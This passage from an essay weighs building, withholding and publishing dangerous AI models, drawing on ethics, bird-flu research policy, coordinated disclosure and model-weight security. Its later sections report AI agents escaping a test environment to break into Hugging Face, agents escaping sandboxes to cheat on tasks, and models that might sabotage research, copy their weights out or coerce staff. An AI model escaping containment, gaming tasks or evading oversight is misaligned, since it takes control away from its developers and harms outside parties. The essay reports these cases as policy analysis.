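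Publication is also irreversible, which raises the standard of evidence a developer needs. It does not make publishing wrong in itself, since nobody can take back a published vaccine recipe either. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that publishing would do 20 units of good and a 10 per cent chance that it would do 100 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 8 units on average. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 4 units but reveal whether publishing was safe, the developer could publish only if it was. Waiting would then be worth 14.4 units on average, so publishing now would be a mistake even though its expected value is positive.

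The same reasoning can favour delaying training. But a developer cannot test a model it has not built, so it may learn little by waiting, except from other people's research.

### Risks that nobody accepted

The people whom a stolen or published model might harm have not agreed to the company building or publishing it. This matters because, as Quinn argues in defence of rights, a man has no real say over his own body if others may injure him whenever they gain more than he loses. His body then seems to belong to the community. A company treats strangers in much the same way if it builds or publishes a model whenever everybody's combined gains exceed their losses.

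If every risk required everyone's consent, though, nobody could drive a car. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a related worry that almost anything we do may cause harm in the far future that we cannot foresee, so a strict rule against doing harm seems to require us to do as little as possible. A workable standard has to take into account how large the risk is, what the people exposed to it get in return, and whether they can object.

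Publishing does worse on the last of these. A developer can still delete a withheld model if a public debate goes against it, but a vote held after publication comes too late. Publishing may do better on what people get in return, because anyone with suitable hardware can use a published model, including many of the people it endangers. When a company withholds a model, people living where it does not offer its service still bear the risk that the model will be stolen, and may get very little in return. So a developer cannot assume that withholding a model is fairer just because it is safer.

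### "Someone else will do it"

Developers often defend what they do by saying that a rival would do it anyway. This defence fails when someone harms another person directly. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death, knowing that his colleague Hans would have done the same if Franz had stayed at home. Hans's willingness to do it does not make Franz any less guilty.

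Enabling harm is different, because publishing a model much like those already public adds little risk. The small added risk is a feature of the act itself, not a reason to be lenient about it. This argument holds only if the substitute is equivalent, would be available at about the same time, and does not exist because of what the developer did.

Douglas doubts that scientists can often meet such conditions. In 2012, influenza researchers agreed to suspend some experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, long enough in principle to develop new rules or defences. Even short delays can add up, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. And a scientist whose own contribution makes no difference may still have a reason not to join a group that collectively does wrong. Many people think this way about their own carbon emissions.

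The excuse that one company's choice makes little difference can apply to building a model but not to publishing it. If four companies are training similar models and all intend to withhold them, one company's decision not to build may change little, but its decision to publish would change a great deal. The excuse can also apply to publishing but not to building. A company whose weights are about to leak could say that publishing them adds hardly any danger, but this would not excuse having built the model, because otherwise there would have been nothing to leak.

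The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how easily people misjudge their rivals. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war came, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively.

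### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his co-authors use Rotblat's story, among others, to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises even if everyone means well. It occurs when several people can each take a step that would affect everybody, and each will take it if they judge that it would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, one person's mistake is enough to make it happen, and such a mistake becomes more likely as more people are able to act.

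Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65 per cent, even though none of them is reckless. Real developers read the same research and share some blind spots, so their errors are not independent. With the same 10 per cent error rate, that would usually make a mistaken release less likely than 65 per cent, but it would also make agreement among the developers less reassuring.

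One remedy is for each developer to demand more evidence than it would if it were deciding alone. In one version of the paper's model, where any of four people could act, each should do so only if they estimate the benefit to be at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Another remedy is to defer to a group decision while still disagreeing with it or, in the paper's phrase, "comply in action, defy in thought".

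Whether the unilateralist's curse applies to building depends on the danger. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever performs it, and that one act is enough. Publishing nearly fits these assumptions, because a file does the same things whoever uploaded it. Building often does not, because a careful company may keep control of a model that a careless one would lose. If each of the ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly building, and each model built has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. If each model built has a 50 per cent chance of escaping, the figure is about 40 per cent. It reaches 65 per cent only if every model built escapes, or if one developer building a model is enough to cause the harm.

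Building raises a further problem because any one developer can undermine a pause that the others want. Everyone able to build such a model could vote on whether to go ahead, but the authors note that the vote could be skewed, since people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. For example, a company that declined on principle to build powerful models would have no vote on whether anyone should. The authors also raise the possibility of letting everyone affected vote, but take no position on it.

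One objection to deferring to the majority is that it would have prevented some useful disclosures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. Had he deferred to those people, the public would not have seen the papers when it did. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, sides with people like Ellsberg. Bostrom and his co-authors answer the objection by suggesting that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The failures can also be hard to undo. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released rabbits in Australia to hunt and to remind him of home, and they ruined large areas of farmland.

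### Is the difference only one of probability?

A comparison of two imaginary companies suggests that a developer is as responsible for building as for publishing. The first company publishes a modest model that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of enabling a massacre. The second builds and withholds a far more capable model. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that thieves will get the model, which would then certainly enable the same massacre. Both companies foresee the harm, neither wants it, and in both cases it would happen through a stranger's free choice. The potential victims have no reason to prefer one risk to the other. It is hard to see why the second company should be less responsible merely because someone would have to steal its model first.

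If extra steps reduced responsibility by themselves, a developer could reduce its own by giving a dangerous model's weights to a partner known to be careless and waiting for them to leak, rather than publishing them. But almost everyone would hold the developer just as responsible as if it had published the weights.

Defenders of a deeper difference reply that the second company still has control. If it notices an intruder in its network, it can cut the connection, whereas the first company can only watch. The 1 per cent figure already allows for this, as someone who thinks only probability matters would point out, but it leaves out what the second company owes people after it builds the model. If that company notices the intruder and does nothing, it commits a fresh wrong, even if 1 per cent was an honest and accurate estimate when it built the model. A publisher cannot commit that wrong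 because it has given up the chance to prevent the theft or the misuse.

Foreseeability is harder to separate from probability. A publisher invites everyone to use its model and can expect some of them to be malicious, while a company with good security is entitled to expect people not to break in. But a company that knows capable thieves are after its weights cannot rely on them to behave as they should. As Bazargan-Forward explains, someone who exploits another person's mistake wrongs that person as well as the victims, by making the mistake part of a crime that person never wanted. This makes the thief's conduct worse without making the company's any better, and the victims can still hold the company to account.

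So whether to build seems to depend mostly on probability, and control matters more for what the developer must do next. A developer may count good security in its favour only to the extent that the security lowers the risk.

None of this helps a developer whose model could cause harm without anyone stealing or misusing it, because that developer could not point to anyone else's free choice in its defence. Quinn describes a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because it is taking the passenger where they want to go. He thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train keeps running on the passenger's behalf. A developer that kept a useful model running while it damaged other people's computers would be in much the same position. However, Fiona Woollard argues that whether the designers and users of machines do harm or only allow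 it depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

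## How have biology and computer security handled this choice?

Biologists and computer security researchers have argued for years over conventions for dangerous research. Biologists have had to ask both whether to publish such research and whether to do it at all. Their best-known dispute was about bird flu.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese thought these figures overstated the death rate because they left out people who caught the virus but never fell seriously ill. The virus did not spread from person to person, but health officials worried that it might mutate and start to.

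Two teams with US government funding each produced a mutated form of the H5N1 flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Fouchier announced his team's result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

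The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers. It had no power to stop publication, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after researchers had submitted them. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the papers only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved researchers would still get the full methods, an arrangement similar to restricted access to an AI model. The board mainly feared that someone would misuse the details. It also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this concern as secondary at first.

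In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues began the research pause, which lasted a year. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The papers had changed, so the reversal does not prove that the board was wrong in December. But even the best decision about publication would have come late, because two laboratories already had the virus and researchers in the field knew it could be made.

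The government then began to review such experiments before funding them. A March 2012 policy required agencies to look closely at proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and let them refuse funding. In February 2013, a framework for H5N1 research set seven conditions that proposals had to meet, including that there was no safer way to answer the same scientific question.

Another condition was that the researchers expected to share their results widely. Taken literally, this meant the government would not pay for an experiment whose results were too dangerous to share, even if the experiment itself was safe enough to do. That makes sense for public health research, where nearly all the benefit comes from other people learning the results. It makes less sense for AI, because a developer can sell a model's answers, or use the model to look for new drugs, without showing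 anyone the weights. Even in biology, the government relaxed the condition in 2017. It then asked only that researchers communicate their results "responsibly", because sharing them widely might sometimes make misuse more likely.

Epstein thinks the most important condition was that nature could have produced the virus. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, it can cause an outbreak only if the laboratory fails, so making it creates a danger without preparing anyone for one they would have faced anyway.

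AI developers reason similarly when they say they must build a dangerous capability because their rivals will soon have it. A "No Blue Sky" rule for AI would require them to provide evidence that their rivals are close to having it. However, while a laboratory's success does not make bird flu mutate faster, one company's success can spur on its rivals.

### From a pause to a ban

In 2014 attention turned to accidents when US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. Epstein notes that these laboratories should have had the best safety procedures of any. The forgotten vials are particularly worrying for AI because files are easier to lose track of than vials, and a company that intends to delete a dangerous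 model needs to know where every copy is.

The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely. It added that risks and benefits are hard to assess because research often produces unexpected results. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them. The Department of Health and Human Services resumed such funding in December 2017, after setting up a review procedure.

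Some researchers objected that reviewing an experiment beforehand requires guesswork, since nobody would need to do the experiment if they knew what it would produce. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether anyone should have started it. Both points apply to training an AI model. AI developers are somewhat better off than virologists because they can test a model during training and stop if they dislike the results, but by then they have a partly trained model to guard.

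In seven years the department reviewed only four proposals under this procedure. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 respondents said that their institutions did work that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of this work was not being reviewed. A rule that applies only to AI models above some level of danger could fail in the same way if developers decide for themselves which models qualify.

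In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy, which left out the "No Blue Sky" principle. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order was also intended to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

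The United States Government (2026) published the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society, including those that make a pathogen more contagious, more resistant to treatment or better able to evade immunity. According to the policy, such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". An independent body must review projects that might turn into such research.

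Agencies had 120 days to write detailed rules. In November 2026 Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running record of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as upcoming, and the projects that officials had flagged remained paused. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the controversy, reports that there are 40 such projects, about half related to tuberculosis. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as worrying that this policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology objects to the prohibition itself and argues for spending money on safer facilities and training instead.

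The ban covers making organisms but not building software that could design them. Purely computational research remains eligible for federal money unless it involves people, institutions or countries that the government considers a concern. A White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology. The ban also leaves out privately funded research, which the government could not stop without further legal action. This gap is serious in virology and would be far bigger in AI, where private companies pay for most of the largest models and a government could not stop them from training one by withholding grants.

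### Mirror bacteria

Biologists began arguing about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and in theory it could threaten all life on Earth. In late 2024, 38 scientists warned of this and called on researchers not to create such bacteria, even with built-in containment.

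The 2026 American policy bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against the work by September 2026. Scientists disagree about whether to ban it.

A careful laboratory could in principle make a mirror bacterium and keep it contained, much as a developer could build a model and withhold it. But almost any chance of escape would be too much, as it is for a model above the intermediate zone. The benefits would also be modest, since chemists can already make useful mirror-image molecules without making a living cell. Holding back was easier because nobody was close to succeeding, so researchers did not have to worry that a rival would get there first.

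Stopping is harder for AI developers because their models already earn them a great deal of money and their competitors are close behind. These pressures do not reduce the danger, so someone who thinks that a future AI system could be as dangerous as a mirror bacterium can acknowledge them and still want developers to stop.

The 2024 policy covered modified pathogens and extinct pathogens that had been revived, so it could have missed an organism designed from scratch, such as a mirror bacterium. AI rules that list known dangerous capabilities could likewise miss new ones.

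### The smallpox genome

The genome of the smallpox virus is in a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, although opponents of open-weight models sometimes argue that nobody would publish the genome of an extremely dangerous virus. Access to the virus itself is restricted. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it, and the 2026 policy bars US federal funding for recreating eradicated pathogens, including this one. A developer that withholds an AI model does the reverse, building the dangerous thing but keeping the information needed to copy it private.

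The arrangement depends on the difficulty of turning a genome into a virus, which takes equipment, skill and synthetic DNA. Nobody had built a virus from its sequence alone when scientists sequenced smallpox in the early 1990s, but a team did so with poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private companies responded by developing ways to check synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers and former White House officials signed in June, calls for making these checks mandatory. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding will have to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

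Weights are more like the virus than the genome, because someone who downloads them can immediately run the model on rented computers. The company that rents out the computers is perhaps the only equivalent of the DNA supplier who might refuse the order. But DNA suppliers can still stop some people who use a published model to plan a biological attack, because they would need materials as well as advice.

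The smallpox genome also shows that information can become more dangerous after publication. Nobody could take it back once people learned to build viruses. A model's weights could likewise become more dangerous if somebody invented a better way to retrain them, so a test on the day of release cannot fully settle whether publishing them was safe.

### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers often publish dangerous information, but they usually warn the software's maker first. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows, for example, tells Microsoft privately and allows a reasonable time to fix it. After that, the finder may publish the flaw, including code that exploits it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure.

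*Thoughts on open source AI* gives the example of SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, too many organisations were using it for Google to warn each one privately. Google therefore announced the break publicly but left out enough detail that others could not immediately repeat it. Everyone had 90 days to fix the problem by no longer using SHA-1.

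The deadline matters as much as the temporary secrecy. If companies knew that a flaw would stay secret, they would have less reason to pay for a repair, and a criminal might later find the flaw. Publishing flaws also helps well-meaning researchers find similar ones. This works because a software company can often write a patch quickly and send it to millions of computers. The published flaw then threatens mainly people who have not installed the patch.

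Nobody can patch human bodies the way they patch software, so biologists are much more reluctant than security researchers to discuss weaknesses openly. Kevin Esvelt had the idea of a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population by making offspring more likely to inherit it. He told nobody, not even his adviser, until he was sure it would help defenders more than attackers.

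In 2019 OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the comparison with computer security was wrong. If the danger was believable fake news, OpenAI had no vendor to ask for a fix, because the weakness was in society as a whole. OpenAI had also set no release date. EFF argued that no finite period of secrecy would reduce the risk anyway. It expected the danger to grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work while the public remained poorly informed, and wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model.

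OpenAI ended the secrecy nine months later by publishing the full model. EFF was still right that delay achieves little if nobody uses the time to fix anything. But its objection is weaker for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its hacking ability. The vendors whose software the model could help people break into can repair the flaws it finds before criminals have a similar model.

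A disclosure deadline could work for individual flaws but not for a hacking model. Publishing a flaw does little harm once enough people have installed a patch. But repairing every flaw a model has found so far does not make its weights safe to publish, because the model can still look for flaws in software that nobody has written yet.

For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the repairs might include new vaccines and better checks on DNA orders, which could take many years. Before training such a model, a developer that expects to withhold it should find out who would do this work and roughly how long it would take. If it can't find out, it should assume it will have to guard the weights indefinitely.

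## Which dangers begin once a model is built?

A developer that has to guard a model's weights indefinitely is exposing other people to danger even if no outsider ever uses the model. In January 2025 most companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why such tests come too late for some dangers. Testing before release suits a product like a car, which can hardly hurt anyone until somebody drives it. A powerful model can hurt people outside the company before it is released, so METR compares it instead to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone uses them.

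| Danger | When it can begin | Who or what does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | When outsiders can use the model | Any malicious user |
| Theft or leak | As soon as there are weights worth copying | Whoever ends up with the copy |
| Accident in testing | During training or the first tests | The model, because the testers failed to contain it |
| Misuse by staff | When staff start using the model | Employees or executives |
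| Unintended goals | During training or internal use | The model |
| Faster building of stronger models | When staff use the model for AI research | The stronger models, or whoever controls them |

Only misuse by the public requires the developer to let outsiders in, and publishing the weights is the most complete way of doing that.

METR considers training much harder to undo than deployment. A developer can stop misuse of a public service by taking it offline, and staff misuse by ending internal use. But if it stops training, the weights can still be stolen. It could delete them, but few companies would willingly delete something so expensive.

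Publishing a model can still add substantial danger. METR says that testing before release is probably necessary because it can prevent harms such as the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. METR also wants developers to test earlier, to secure their existing weights before training anything stronger, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. That last rule could allow a company with excellent security to build a model that a careless company should not.

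### Theft and leaks

A theft can do harm only if someone reaches the weights, copies them out of the developer's network and runs them elsewhere. The thief could be an outside hacker, an employee or a partner who received the weights legitimately. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because a thief who has them can use the model directly.

Some of the models inside a company are more dangerous than any it would release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, describes several kinds. Companies keep versions that never refuse a request, for use in safety tests. They train other models to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study this behaviour. They also give some models extra training in dangerous subjects to find out how harmful a published version could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. A developer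 that carefully checks whether a model is safe to publish may therefore create a version that would do much more harm if it leaked than the model itself. The essay warns that some of these versions may never be fully evaluated, because nobody intends to release them.

The *International AI Safety Report* had found no confirmed theft of weights by December 2025, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes other kinds of breach. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured a content system and revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview earlier than it intended. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April a group of unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched the model's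 limited release.

The April breach is the most worrying of these because of what Mythos Preview can do, but the intruders gained use of the model, not its weights. Meta's first LLaMA model is still the best-documented case of leaked weights.

Companies' defences are a better guide to the risk than the short list of known thefts. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a report that its chief executive wrote with RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five levels of security by how capable an attacker each would stop. Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 would probably stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 could plausibly stop those states' top-priority operations.

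*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3. Anthropic has adopted some measures close to level 4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how quickly data can leave its network. The limit on data is especially useful for protecting weights, because the files are so large. Still, on this assessment the leading companies are two levels below the security they would need against a government determined to steal a particular model.

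Governments seem to want model weights. Amodei quotes a 2025 speech in Paris by the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. It is unclear from the quotation whether Vance meant weights, research secrets or something else.

Several moderately capable attackers can together pose a large risk. Suppose that five intelligence agencies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing a given model in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent, in the first year and about 54 per cent over three years. In the earlier example, where the model brought 10 units of benefit, a 54 per cent chance of escape would make it too dangerous to build if escape caused more than about 19 units of harm. Nobody outside the agencies knows the real chances, and the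 agencies may not either.

AI is also letting attackers work faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation that someone can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that once had months to repair its systems may now have less than a day. It can use its own models to find the flaws first, which gives it some reason to build them but does little to justify poor security around them.

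A developer also has to protect what it learned by building the model. RAND has published a separate framework for securing algorithmic insights, the methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation, but they are less immediately useful to a thief, who would still need enough computing power to train a model. Destroying every copy of a dangerous model's weights does not fully reverse the decision to build it, because the knowledge of how to make it remains.

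### Does a likely leak make publishing unimportant?

antirez, whose real name is Salvatore Sanfilippo, considers open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks, partly because a single insider could leak a closed one. He has two further reasons. Developers can filter dangerous science out of an open model's training data, and the people who maintain open-source software need capable models to find their own security bugs. At present, he writes, maintainers outside the companies' access programmes miss bugs that they could have found, while people with "the right interests" can use the best hacking models or retrain open ones for the purpose.

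His argument is persuasive about the open models that companies publish today, but much weaker for a model withheld because it is dangerous. A leak would amount to publication only if the thief posted the weights online, and an intelligence agency that stole a hacking model would have strong reason to keep it secret. If the chance of theft is 50 per cent, and a secretive thief would do a fifth of the harm that publication would, then withholding the model still avoids 90 per cent of the harm expected from publishing it.

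Most people who misuse published models could never have stolen them. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately retrained to remove safeguards. He also reported that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities to moderate the content. These offenders didn't need an insider or hacking skill to get the models, because somebody had published the weights.

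So antirez gives developers a strong reason to spend more on security, and critics of open models a reason to pay more attention to what happens inside the laboratories, but he gives no reason to publish a dangerous model. If anything, a likely leak supports the escape argument against building one.

### Accidents during testing

A developer cannot learn how dangerous a model is without trying out its dangerous abilities. To measure hacking skill, testers have to give the model something to hack, and they often remove safeguards that would make it refuse. They rely on the test environment to keep the model away from real computers. If the environment has a weakness that the testers missed, a model that is good enough at hacking may find it. Testing is both more important and riskier for more capable models.

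In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, hundreds of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

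The incident did limited damage, and antirez calls its outcome "a joke". It revealed a more serious problem with oversight, since the company that ran the test learned of the attack from the victim. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. Other companies had the problem too. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

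On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, in a case that *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) calls "sweeping". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public models while it trained and tested experimental ones. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is an alarming number, though it doesn't show how many of the cases were serious.

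The suit concerns harm that did not depend on OpenAI releasing anything. California relies partly on the law of public nuisance, under which a factory can be liable for poisoning its neighbours' air even if nobody buys what it makes. But the state does not ask OpenAI to stop building powerful models. It accepts in its complaint that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth if companies develop it safely, and it objects to how OpenAI tested its models.

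Publishing such a model would probably lead to more accidents of the same kind. Thousands of people would run agents on it, most of them with weaker containment than OpenAI's and no security team. But a laboratory accident tends to involve the newest model, before the rest of the world has had a chance to prepare. By the time developers publish something similar, companies such as Hugging Face may know what to look for.

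### Misuse by staff and unintended goals

People inside a company who have access to a dangerous model could misuse it. METR worries about employees who do so for ideological or practical reasons, and about a handful of people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders cannot guard against an ability they have never heard of. For example, whoever has a model that can make a convincing photograph of anything can easily fool people who do not know about it, because they have not learned to treat photographs with suspicion.

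antirez is less worried about governments, because a terrible government policy requires many people to agree to carry it out. That is some comfort about today's institutions. It would be less of a comfort if AI agents could do the work of the people who might have refused.

A model could also cause harm in internal use without anyone misusing it. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to pursue the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Staff then give it access to code, computers and other agents for its work. If its aims conflict with theirs, it can use that access to evade their control, and they may not notice if they rely on other AI systems to check its work. According to METR, such a model could, for example, sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

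The broadest evidence on this comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without people's knowledge, was plausible on a minimal scale, because the agents already at work in these companies may have been both able and motivated to start one. This finding is only about starting such a deployment, which is much easier than hiding it for long or keeping it going once people try to stop it.

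The Hugging Face attack supports part of this account, since many agents worked together outside their limits for days before OpenAI noticed. It is weaker evidence that models have hostile aims. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to "leave the building". They seem to have carried an assigned task much too far. That could be catastrophic with a more capable model, but it is a different fault from wanting to escape.

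Publishing may add less to this danger than to any other in the table, because an agent inside a leading laboratory may be able to access thousands of specialised chips and the code for the next model, while a copy on a rented machine cannot. Publication still matters, because other people may keep running a model for years after its developer discovers that it has a harmful goal, and some of them will not care what its goal is.

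### Models that help to build stronger models

A company can use a model it hasn't released to write research code, run experiments and design its successor. The successor then does the same work better, and the company may reach dangerous abilities sooner than it or anyone else has prepared for, even if nobody outside the company has access to any of these models.

Whether the process speeds up without limit depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose that each generation of models doubles the speed of research and that the first generation took 12 months to build. If each new generation takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third just under 7. Even an endless series of generations would take only 48 months in total, so progress would accelerate until the company ran short of something else, such as chips or electricity. If each generation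 takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows despite the models' help. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined this question with a more realistic economic model in a July 2026 research note listed by METR.

Companies have not yet shown convincingly that they are far from the danger. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with this question and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions, and noted earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. In another note, METR argues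 that AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do.

This danger leads danielms to call for an immediate stop to frontier development. The demand is deliberately narrow and would not require banning open-weight models, AI in general or data centres. danielms thinks some of those bans might even be counterproductive. Companies' internal models are far ahead of open ones at AI research, and the essay, citing an assessment by METR, adds that the gap is probably widening.

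If that is right, today's open models contribute little to a runaway process, and someone who fears such a process should worry mainly about the leading laboratories. But if a company published its best internal model, every rival and government with a large enough data centre could use it for AI research the same week. The shortage of computing power would limit them to perhaps a few dozen, but each could start the process that danielms fears, and some would be less careful than the company that published the model.

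The timing of a stop matters too. If the leading companies stopped before building a model that could start a runaway process, and makers of open models were allowed to catch up but not go further, open models would stay below the dangerous level. If the companies stopped just after building one, somebody could steal it from their servers, and makers of open models would need to stop short of matching it. A government that wanted to halt only frontier development would then have to restrict open models as well.

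## How long does withholding a model keep its capabilities from others?

As long as makers of open-weight models keep catching up, withholding a model only delays public access to similar capabilities. In the best-documented case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to sell it because of its hacking ability. Less than five months later, at the end of August, the Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which in Anthropic's tests was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into working attacks.

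### Mythos Preview

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic launched Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model commercially. Selected organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own software before criminals had anything similar. About 50 took part at first, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the announcement, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept this class of model from the public for nine weeks, and it still keeps the weights private.

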